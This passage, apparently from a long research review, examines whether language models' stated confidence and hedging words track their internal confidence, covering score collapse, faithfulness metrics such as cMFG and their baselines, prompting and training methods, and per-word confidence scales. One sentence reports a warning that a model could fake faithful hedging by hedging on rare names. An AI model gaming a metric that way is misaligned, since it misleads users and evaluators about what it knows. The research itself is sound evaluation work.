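Averaging internal and stated confidence over groups of answers raises the correlation between them. For example, 1,000 answers with a correlation of 0.20 could be sorted by internal confidence and split into ten groups of 100. Averaging both scores within each group mostly cancels out the random variation in stated confidence but keeps the slight upward trend from group to group. The correlation between the ten pairs of averages would typically be about 0.9, although the correlation across individual answers would still be 0.20. When Ni and colleagues averaged their own data this way, Llama 2's correlation on search queries rose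 from 0.24 to 0.75, and ChatGPT's from 0.22 to 0.95.

The correlation of 0.483 also partly reflects a difference between base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models tend to have higher averages on both scores, so combining the two groups produces a positive correlation even if neither group shows one by itself. When Zhang and colleagues separated the groups, the correlation fell to 0.26 for base models and to almost exactly zero for instruction-tuned ones.

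These two figures are easy to misread, since they still compare averages. They mean that a tuned model's average internal confidence in a setting is no guide to its average stated confidence there. They do not mean that tuned models have no association from answer to answer. On that measure, the tuned models actually score slightly higher, as the paired comparisons show:

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Base | *p*-value |
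|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on individual answers | 0.172 | 0.118 | 0.054 |
| Distance between stated and internal confidence | 0.271 | 0.241 | 0.044 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.287 | 0.191 | below 0.001 |

The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if tuning had no effect. Only the difference in calibration, mentioned earlier, is well supported. The evidence for a larger distance is weak, and the higher correlation could be due to chance.

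The correlations also varied widely around the 0.135 average. With one of the prompts, the correlation for the base model Qwen2.5-14B was 0.82 on a task about combining concepts and −0.09 on one about cause and effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the correlation is higher on easier tasks, but this trend was statistically reliable only when they left out one of the eight tasks. That task was Ruin Names, which involves spotting humorous misspellings of film and artist names. Accuracy on it was low, but the correlation was high.

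In the two tasks with free-form answers, the internal measure was semantic entropy over five samples, with its sign reversed so that higher meant more confident. Ten Llama and Mistral models have results for both base and tuned versions. On TriviaQA, the correlations average 0.40 for the tuned versions and 0.19 for the base ones. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, they average 0.08 and −0.03. The TriviaQA averages are much higher than 0.135, perhaps partly because the stated score was also averaged over the five samples, which removes some noise. The prompts contained example answers with random confidence scores, which could have lowered the correlations.

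### When nearly every answer gets 95

One reason stated confidence is only weakly associated with internal probabilities is that models use very few different numbers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They suggest that models may be imitating how people talk about confidence.

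In an extreme case of this from the same paper, GPT-4 was prompted to reason step by step through a set of maths word problems. It got 93.6% of them right and gave a confidence of 100% every time. Its ECE was good, at only 0.064, but its confidence was useless for finding the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

This narrowing is often called score collapse. Suppose the model in the five-answer example had stated 0.95 for four answers and 0.90 for the other. Pearson's correlation would be 0.70 if the 0.90 had gone to answer A, 0.12 if it had gone to C, and −0.76 if it had gone to E. The correlation depends entirely on which answer gets the 0.90, because the other four are tied. Instruction-tuned models often have the same problem with their internal probabilities, which crowd towards 1.

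Changes between model versions fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the average correlation fell from 0.34 in Qwen2.5 base models to 0.22 in their Qwen3 successors. In the 14-billion-parameter versions, the standard deviation of the stated scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points on the ten-point scale. Llama 3.1 had more varied scores and a higher correlation than Llama 3.

The examples in a prompt can also cause collapse. Base models given two worked examples with confidence scores did best when the scores were close but not identical, such as 5 and 6. Two identical scores made the models' own scores less varied, and a very high score pushed them towards 8 to 10.

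In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. The model used eight different values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95. Across four datasets, each model's five most common values made up an average of 92% of scores from Qwen3-32B and 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning before the answer barely reduced this collapse onto a few values, and a scale from 0 to 9 made it worse.

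Many of the film-review labels had the same confidence score, which limited the possible cut-offs for discarding the least confident answers. Discarding 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate, just short of a 98% target, but the next available cut-off discarded 39.7%.

The remedy in the paper uses the probabilities of the digits that the model could have written. Instead of taking "95" at face value, it calculates

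confidence = Σ 10*d* × *P*(tens digit is *d*) + Σ *d* × *P*(units digit is *d*)

where *d* runs from 0 to 9. Imagine two answers that both get a printed score of 95. For one, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.80 and 8 with probability 0.20, which contributes 88. The units digit is 5 with probability 0.70, 0 with probability 0.20 and 8 with probability 0.10, which adds 4.3, for a total of 92.3. For the other, the tens digit is split 0.55 to 0.45 between 9 and 8, and the units digit 0.90 to 0.10 between 5 and 0. Its total is 90.0. (The method is approximate, since it uses only the units probabilities that follow the tens digit the model actually wrote.)

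This weighting raised the number of different scores per dataset from between 8 and 12 to between 630 and 2,227. Reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews now required discarding only 28.1% of the labels. A measure of accuracy across all possible cut-offs improved by 2.3 percentage points, but that measure penalises ties. AUROC rose by only 0.9 points, and ECE hardly changed (0.235 before and 0.234 after). The weighting therefore recovers some detail missing from the printed number, but it does not correct overconfidence. It also requires access to token probabilities, so ordinary chatbot users cannot use it.

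Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the weighted score with correctness, not with the probability of the answer. Their result shows that the digits contain more information than the model prints, but not whether using that information would bring stated confidence closer to token probability.

### Is stated confidence a lossy channel?

Zhang and colleagues interpret stated confidence as a lossy channel from internal confidence to text, meaning that some information about the internal confidence is lost when the model states a number. If a model states 9 out of 10 for many different internal probabilities, readers cannot recover those probabilities from the 9, but any variation that remains in the stated numbers can still be useful.

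In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a finer confidence scale carried more usable information. They drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano and combined them by vote. Simple majority voting was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three verbal levels of confidence raised this to 75.3%, and weighting it by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. The experiment tested only one small model.

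In a regression over 363 settings, those with more widely spread stated scores had higher correlations with internal confidence, but also larger distances from it. If the internal probabilities are nearly all close to 1, a model that uses the whole scale will often be far from them. The regression can't show that increasing the spread would cause either effect. Part of the link with correlation is arithmetic, since scores that hardly vary have little variation to share with internal confidence.

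Another of the team's experiments is harder to explain with the idea of a lossy channel. The team tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the eight tasks with fixed options, putting short remarks before the task. Some remarks were critical, telling the model that its last answer was full of mistakes. Some were flattering, calling it a genius, and others were unrelated to the model or the task, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy."

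| Text before the task | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.178 |

All three kinds of text raised stated confidence and lowered the correlation. Criticism raised confidence about as much as the remark about the toaster did, though it should have lowered confidence if the models had treated it as evidence about their ability. Much of the effect may therefore come from having any extra text. Approval had the largest effect, so tone may also matter. The table does not show whether the remarks also changed the internal probabilities. Such a change could explain part of the drop in correlation.

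Stated confidence is influenced by parts of the prompt that have no bearing on the answer. This would not happen if converting token probability to a stated number only discarded information, so "noisy" describes the conversion at least as well as "lossy". A weak correlation also does not establish that the model derives the stated number from token probability. The model might estimate its confidence separately, and the two scores might correlate only because both track difficulty.

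Zhang and colleagues also instructed the models to make sure that their reported confidence reflected the softmax probabilities from their final layer. The average stated confidence was 8.40 and the correlation was 0.223, neither significantly different from the result without the instruction.

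## Whether hedging words match internal confidence

Chatbots rarely state their confidence as a number unless asked, so any doubt usually appears as a hedge. Comparing hedges with internal confidence requires a way to score how much confidence the wording conveys.

### Scoring a hedged answer

The usual method comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). It splits a response into claims and gives each claim two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from the response. Internal confidence is sampling consistency, the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. For a response with *n* claims,

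faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a chatbot describes Thomas Jefferson by writing, "He was the third US president. I think he was born in 1743." Researchers then put the same question to the model 20 more times. One of the new answers contradicts the first claim and 14 contradict the second, so the internal confidence is 0.95 for the presidency and 0.30 for the birth year. If a plain statement has a decisiveness of 1.00 and "I think" lowers it to 0.65, the score depends on where the hedge goes. (These figures are invented.)

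| Where "I think" appears | Gap for the presidency | Gap for the birth year | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| Birth year only | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Presidency only | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Both claims | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.675 |

The gaps are absolute values, so too much hedging on one claim cannot make up for too little on another.

Vague claims get higher confidence under this rule because fewer answers contradict them. If the 20 answers give different years in the 1740s, "in the 1740s" has a confidence of 1.00. A model can therefore become more faithful by being less specific, without hedging.

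In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) changed the rule to suit longer responses, which may not all mention the same things. A repeated answer counts as 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it does neither. If eight answers support a claim, two contradict it and ten leave it out, its confidence is the average, 0.65. Under the original rule it would be 0.90.

### How good is the judge?

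Asking people to rate thousands of answers would be slow, so a second language model does it. The model receives a few scored examples, picks out the claims in each response and rates how decisively each is stated. Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra for this and to decide which repeated answers contradict a claim. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on Gemini Ultra's decisions about contradiction correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

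Decisiveness is harder to judge. The 2024 team inserted hedges such as "highly likely" into 100 answers and found that the judge's average score for each hedge generally agreed with a survey of how people read it. But when Liu and colleagues tested the original set-up on 300 hedged answers, its scores correlated at only 0.21 with the human ratings. Their own judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash with a different prompt, reached 0.67. Averaging may explain part of the conflict, since a judge's scores can be unreliable on single answers and still give a reasonable average for each hedge.

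Even the better judge's prompt has some odd examples. One gives 0.689 to a statement containing "probably", while another gives 0.267 to one containing "likely". A third gives 0.129 to a statement that there is little chance anyone other than a named man directed a film, even though this means he almost certainly did.

An unreliable judge weakens any measured correlation between hedging and internal confidence, so some of the mismatch in the early studies may be measurement error. Unreliability matters much less for answers without hedges, which any reasonable judge will score near 1. A judge that interprets hedges as people do could also underrate how well a model's hedges match its confidence if the model uses "probably" consistently but for a different level of confidence than people do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* investigates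 this possibility.

### Averaging evenly over confidence levels

The simplest score, a model's average faithfulness over all its answers, can be high even if the model never hedges. Such a model has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its average faithfulness equals its average internal confidence. If its confidence is 0.95 on 900 answers and 0.25 on the other 100, it scores 0.88, even though it states the 100 doubtful answers as fact.

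Yona and colleagues therefore introduced the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. It sorts answers by internal confidence into ten bins of equal width, averages faithfulness within each bin, and averages the ten results, so the 100 doubtful answers count as much as 900 would. cMFG is the expected faithfulness when internal confidence is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Giving every bin equal weight makes models with different levels of knowledge easier to compare. But a bin with five answers then counts as much as one with 500, so the result no longer reflects the mix of answers a user would see.

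### What a model can score without tracking its confidence

If a model gives every claim the same decisiveness *d*, its expected cMFG is

1 − ∫₀¹ |*d* − *c*| d*c* = 1 − [*d*² + (1 − *d*)²] / 2

The average gap is the area of two triangles, one for confidence levels below *d* and one for levels above it. Some values are:

| Decisiveness of every claim | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (never hedges) | 0.50 |
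| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that put "there's an even chance that" before every answer would score 0.75, even though its hedges would be the same whether its internal confidence was high or low.

The same approach works for wording that varies independently of confidence. The expected score is then 0.75 minus the average of (*d* − 0.5)². If decisiveness is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the score is 0.67. If it is randomly either 0 or 1, the score is 0.50. Wording unrelated to confidence can score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75, depending on how strong the hedges are.

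A model can score above 0.50 by hedging everything a little, so such a score does not by itself show that hedges follow internal confidence. A score above 0.75 rules this out, but a lower score has to be compared with the score the same hedges would get in random order.

The literature mostly treats 0.50 as the baseline. In the 2024 paper, it is the score for a model that always answers decisively or at a random level of decisiveness, but a random level gives 0.50 only if the levels are extreme. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.50 as the score whenever decisiveness and confidence are completely uncorrelated, and Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper on hallucinations gives it for any strategy independent of confidence. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model that hedges uniformly provides no signal, yet such a model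 could score 0.75.

Some studies report other evidence, such as correlations, plots or the number of times a model used each hedge, that helps show whether hedging words match internal confidence. Without it, many of the published scores are ambiguous.

### The first results

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on factual questions from PopQA, which covers people and works that are often obscure, and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. They left out ambiguous questions so that any uncertainty would come from the model's knowledge rather than the question.

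With an ordinary prompt, all scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. None of the models hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. The small excess over 0.50 probably comes from the binning. With twenty samples, confidence can only be a multiple of 0.05, and if each bin includes its upper edge, a model that never hedges will score about 0.52.

Another prompt instructed the models to hedge if they were uncertain. Gemini Ultra's score rose to 0.70 on PopQA, the highest in the study, but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding four worked examples raised GPT-4's PopQA score from 0.58 to 0.63 and lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53. Inviting the models to give a less specific answer when unsure had almost no effect.

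A model could score 0.70 by giving every claim the same decisiveness, about 0.72. The 2024 paper plots decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and the correlation was weak. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones as fact, so much of the improvement may have come from hedging more rather than from hedging the inconsistent answers.

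### A wider test, and a problem with the score

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, covering trivia, science, maths and detecting false statements. When the models were not told to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of five prompts for each model and dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Four differently worded requests to express uncertainty worked about equally well.

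Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones in the same family, and instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions. With the best prompts, for example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.60 after tuning and 0.53 before. Some of this advantage may again come from following instructions better, since the best prompts ask for hedging.

Some of the low scores are hard to trust. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of detecting hallucinations, when the prompt did not ask for hedges. But if a model's internal confidence in a single claim is 0.5, the gap between that and the confidence its wording expresses cannot exceed 0.5. If all confidence levels are equally represented, the lowest possible cMFG for single-claim answers is 0.25, and uneven confidence within the ten bins can lower it only to about 0.20. Scores near zero therefore suggest that some bins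 were empty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, point out that empty or sparse bins make cMFG unstable and dependent on how researchers handle those bins.

This problem also affects one of the best-known results in *MetaFaith*, that calibration methods aimed at correctness can make models less faithful. The team tried three such methods with four models on four datasets:

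| Method | What it changes | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt to hedge only) | nothing further | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Temperature scaling | rescales the confidence estimate | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) | gives relevant tokens more weight in the confidence estimate | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | prompts the model to list facts and reflect before it gives its confidence | 0.17 to 0.29 |

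Temperature scaling raised the score in 8 of the 16 combinations and lowered it in 5. The scores for the other two methods fell sharply. But empty bins probably caused at least part of the drop, because all the SAR scores are lower than any wording could produce for single-claim answers if every bin contained at least one.

SAR also changes only the researchers' estimate of internal confidence, so the score can fall even when the model's words stay exactly the same. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that SAR made the model speak less faithfully. Fact-and-Reflection does change what the model writes, so its lower scores are more relevant, though several are also suspiciously low.

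The general point does not depend on these figures, because calibration and faithfulness conflict whenever a model consistently repeats a mistake. *MetaFaith* found mostly weak to moderate associations between cMFG and measures of calibration. Its results show that improving one does not guarantee improving the other, but they are poor evidence of how much calibration methods harm faithfulness.

### Prompts about self-reflection

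*MetaFaith* is also the name of the team's remedy, a procedure for writing system prompts about metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write these prompts from a template. One type tells the model to use intermediate notes to reflect on its confidence, and another describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty. The most successful type adds examples of hedging language to that description.

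The prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61% and largely preserved accuracy. They raised models' average scores by up to 0.24 compared with simply asking them to hedge. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time, but this does not show that the hedges were in the right places.

To see whether the talk of self-awareness mattered, Liu and colleagues removed it and kept the advice about hedging. These are the results on PopQA, where a range covers the averages for the two models that wrote the prompts:

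| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging advice only | Self-awareness and hedging advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Between half and about three-quarters of the improvement came from hedging advice alone. The description of self-awareness added to the improvement in every case, but it may have done so by encouraging the models to hedge more often or more moderately, rather than by giving them better access to their internal confidence.

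The prompts clearly moved the models away from constant certainty, but it is much less clear whether they also led the models to hedge more on answers in which they had less internal confidence. The highest score in the table, 0.75, is exactly what a model would get by hedging every answer at the midpoint. The correlations that *MetaFaith* lists between decisiveness and confidence do not show whether this happened, because they compare averages across datasets rather than individual answers.

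### Training a model on its own consistency

Eikema and colleagues trained the model to hedge instead of changing the prompt. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, and for each answer they calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. They converted this share into one of nine hedges, from "impossible" to "certain", using a table based on research into how people interpret probability words. They then added the hedges to the answers and trained the model on the hedged answers.

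For instance, suppose six of the ten answers name one film director, three name another and one names a third. Each of the six agrees with five of the other nine, or 0.56, so its hedge in the training text would be "likely". Each of the three scores 0.22, which becomes "unlikely", and the last scores 0, which becomes "impossible". The training data includes all ten answers, so the model should learn how to hedge whichever one it produces. The method needs no correct answers, because it trains the hedges to match only the model's own consistency.

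There were two versions. In one, another language model worked the hedge into the sentence, and in the other, a fixed phrase such as "It is likely" followed the answer. The results on PopQA were:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to hedge | Trained, hedge in the sentence | Trained, hedge after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
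| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The two scores above 0.75 are too high for hedges that ignore confidence. The paper also reports how often the 13-billion-parameter model used each hedge, which allows a more exact comparison. If each hedge's decisiveness is the midpoint of its range in the table, assigning the same hedges at random would give a cMFG of about 0.63 for either version. The actual scores were 0.78 and 0.73, so even the hedges of the version below 0.75 track confidence to some extent. This comparison is better evidence than the improvement over 0.50.

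The larger OLMo model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Replacing the nine hedges with a different set gave 0.80, as did using one common method of random sampling. On 100 answers, the decisiveness scores from the judge, GPT-5, had a correlation of 0.92 with the researchers' labels. But those labels followed the same table as the training, so the correlation is stronger evidence that the judge followed the table than that ordinary readers would interpret the answers the same way.

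These faithful answers can be strange to read. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model said it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. This is faithful if the model rarely gives that name, but a person would more naturally say, "I don't know, maybe Bryan Elsley." When the hedge was part of the sentence, the larger OLMo model described 34% of its PopQA answers as "impossible" and another 20% as "almost impossible". Disagreement among ten samples is a poor reason to call an answer impossible rather than a guess.

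The training modestly lowered the larger OLMo model's accuracy, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with an ordinary prompt, depending on the dataset and version. Compared with the prompt to hedge, accuracy fell by as much as 6.9 points on Natural Questions. The method also doesn't correct errors that the model makes consistently, and the model learns to state them as certain.

### The figures in 2026

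A revised score called cMFG* avoids empty bins by covering only the range of confidence that a model uses. Each bin holds the same number of answers, and wider bins get more weight. Gani and colleagues used it to score hedging in written reasoning, where two models averaged 0.66 and 0.67 against sampling consistency. Across all their models and tasks, the correlation between decisiveness and sampling consistency was only 0.10. Moderate scores can therefore occur even when decisiveness barely tracks consistency, as the calculation for cMFG suggests.

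The new score's baseline also depends on the range of the model's internal confidence. If confidence runs from *a* to *b*, a model that always hedges at the middle of that range will score about 1 − (*b* − *a*)/4, which is 0.75 when confidence runs from 0 to 1 and 0.875 when it never falls below 0.5. A model that never hedges will score (*a* + *b*)/2, which is 0.50 for the full range and 0.75 for the narrower one. Scores for models with different ranges are therefore not directly comparable, and a high score is weaker evidence of matching when the range is narrow.

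*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent broad comparison. Even with *MetaFaith* prompts, average cMFG* across ten datasets was 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their scores on PopQA were lower, at 0.50, 0.59 and 0.62. The greater knowledge of more capable models has not been enough to solve the problem, and none of these averages is high enough by itself to show that hedging words track internal confidence.

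The same paper reports much higher scores for two small models after a new kind of training. The model first learns to put a confidence number after every sentence. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for numbers close to its sampling consistency, as well as for correct answers, calibration and the required format. The model also predicts what share of its numbers will be close enough to count as faithful. If a response is more faithful than the average of its group, the training multiplies its extra credit for faithfulness by 1 + *Z*, where

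*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A model that predicts 0.9 when the actual share is 0.5 has its credit multiplied by 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Finally, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the answer, replacing each number with a suitable hedge.

| Average cMFG* | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
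| Eikema and colleagues' training | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Learning with self-prediction, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Self-prediction made a large difference for Qwen and a small one for Llama. Most of Qwen's gain was on tasks unlike the PopQA questions used in training. On PopQA itself, the gain over standard reinforcement learning was only from 0.75 to 0.85.

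Llama's rise from 0.60 to 0.84 may compare scores measured in different ways. Its starting results on all ten datasets are identical to those in *MetaFaith*, which used the older metric and the best prompt for each dataset, so the researchers may have carried those figures over. The comparison with standard reinforcement learning does not depend on the starting score.

The results in the table are also less favourable to training on hedged samples. Eikema and colleagues had reported scores of 0.71 to 0.79 on PopQA for the better version of their method, but it averaged 0.66 and 0.67 in this wider test. It left Llama's average accuracy at 31% and lowered Qwen's from 55% to 38%. It helped mostly on factual questions like those used in training.

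Liu and colleagues plotted stated against internal confidence on PopQA and found that their new training method worked about equally well at every confidence level, while the original models and those trained on hedged samples did badly at low confidence. These plots show more directly than the average score whether stated confidence tracks internal confidence, because a model that used the same hedge for every answer would produce a flat line.

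However, this success came from a system of two models, in which the trained model supplies the numbers and another model chooses words to match. The result shows that hedges can follow internal confidence closely when training explicitly aims for this, but not that chatbots ordinarily choose their hedges this way.

A model might also learn to predict from the question how consistent its answers will be. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could imitate faithful hedging by, for example, hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. On PopQA, where obscure subjects are common, such a rule could produce a good score without the model using any information about its own state.

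## Whether a model gives hedging words a steady meaning of its own

Decisiveness depends on how people read each hedge, so a model could get a poor faithfulness score and still use its hedges consistently. Suppose it writes "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence is about 0.8 and "probably" whenever it is about 0.5. Most readers would misjudge the model's confidence, but anyone who knew its habits could infer it from the words.

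People don't share one scale for hedging words either. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) found in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* that radiologists differ in which hedging words they use, with one often writing "may" and another "likely". A doctor who reads one radiologist's reports every day can learn what they mean by "likely". Perhaps users could learn a chatbot's scale in the same way.

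This argument from private usage sets a weaker standard than matching human usage. The model has to use each hedge at roughly the same internal confidence wherever the hedge appears, and use different hedges at different levels of confidence. Steadiness alone is not enough, because hedges picked at random would also be steady. They would all have about the same average confidence on a task, so the choice of hedge would not indicate how confident the model was.

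### Marker internal confidence

Liu and Cohan tested this weaker standard in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They call a hedge such as "probably" a marker, and count the absence of a hedge as a marker too. For each marker, they average the model's internal confidence over the sentences where it uses that marker on a given task, and call the result marker internal confidence. They measure internal confidence as sampling consistency over 20 further answers.

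Suppose a model uses "probably" in four sentences with internal confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, and "perhaps" in four with 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. (These figures are invented.) The marker internal confidence is the average for each word, 0.70 for "probably" and 0.50 for "perhaps". If the next "probably" on the same task has an internal confidence of 0.85, that average is off by 0.15. If "probably" averages 0.95 on an easier task, the average from the first task is 0.25 too low there.

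Liu and Cohan tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families on 11 datasets covering obscure facts, science, language understanding and hallucination detection. They prompted the models to hedge precisely, with at most one marker per sentence. They then used another model to pick out the markers, and kept those that appeared at least ten times. The models hedged much more often under this prompt than they usually do, so the results describe hedging on request.

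### One model's words on different tasks

These are some of the values for Qwen3 32B. SimpleQA is a set of hard factual questions, and SciQ consists of science exam questions.

| Word | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | SciQ | Average of all 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
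| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The average internal confidences for the six hedging words are in a sensible order, and "possibly" comes below "probably" on all 11 tasks, though "might" has the highest value of the six on SimpleQA. But the values also vary by task, and "possibly" on SciQ (0.86) is higher than "probably" on PopQA (0.66). Across all 66 values, the task accounts for about 80% of the variance and the word for about 11%. The word's share would probably be larger if the six included a stronger expression of doubt, such as "uncertain", which has a value of 0.35 on PopQA.

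Hedging words carry some information about internal confidence within a task. On PopQA, the standard deviation of internal confidence is 0.18 for "probably" and 0.16 for "possibly". If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a random "probably" sentence has higher internal confidence than a random "possibly" sentence about three times in four.

Human usage also shifts with context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event was common. Something similar may be happening in language models, since a marker's value tends to rise with the model's accuracy on a task. The correlation is 0.66 for Qwen3 32B and 0.63 for GPT-5.

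### Results for the other models

Five of the study's measures matter most here:

- Variation across tasks is the standard deviation of one marker's values on different tasks, divided by their mean.
- Spread between markers is the same calculation for different markers on one task.
- Error within a task is the average gap between a marker's learned value and the internal confidence of new sentences that use it on the same task.
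- Error across tasks is the same gap when the value comes from one task and the new sentences come from another.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the order of the markers on one task and their order on another.

| Model | Variation across tasks | Spread between markers | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
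| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Every model's error is larger across tasks than within them, and GPT-5's is more than twice as large. In 12 of the 13 models, a single marker also varies more across tasks than different markers vary on the same task. A reader who doesn't know the type of question would therefore learn little from the model's choice of hedge.

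A low error is evidence that a model gives its hedging words a steady meaning only if it is lower than the error from using one average for the whole task. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors in the table, but its markers also have very similar values. If nearly all of a model's sentences had an internal confidence near 0.9, every marker would average about 0.9 and every prediction would be close, even if the model chose its hedges at random.

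The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the error across tasks falls from 0.26 to 0.13, but the spread between markers also falls, from 0.24 to 0.17. The lower error could mean that larger models use hedging words more steadily, or only that their internal confidence is high more often because they know more answers.

### Hedging or not hedging

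The rank correlations are more encouraging, with ten of the 13 models scoring 0.69 or higher. However, the rankings include sentences without a hedge, which tend to have high internal confidence on every task. One item that always ranks first can raise a rank correlation considerably. If the order of four hedges on one task has a correlation of 0 with their order on another, adding unhedged sentences at the top of both lists raises the correlation to 0.50 without changing the order of the hedges.

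When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the average over all 13 fell from 0.73 to 0.39. It fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.76 to almost zero for Gemini 3 Flash. It rose to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B and stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3 1.7B. For most models, then, the difference between hedging and not hedging is the part of the private scale that carries over best from task to task.

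A self-awareness prompt adapted from *MetaFaith* reduced the spread between markers in all four models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This is consistent with the idea that such prompts may work partly by making the wording more moderate.

### Could a reader learn the scale?

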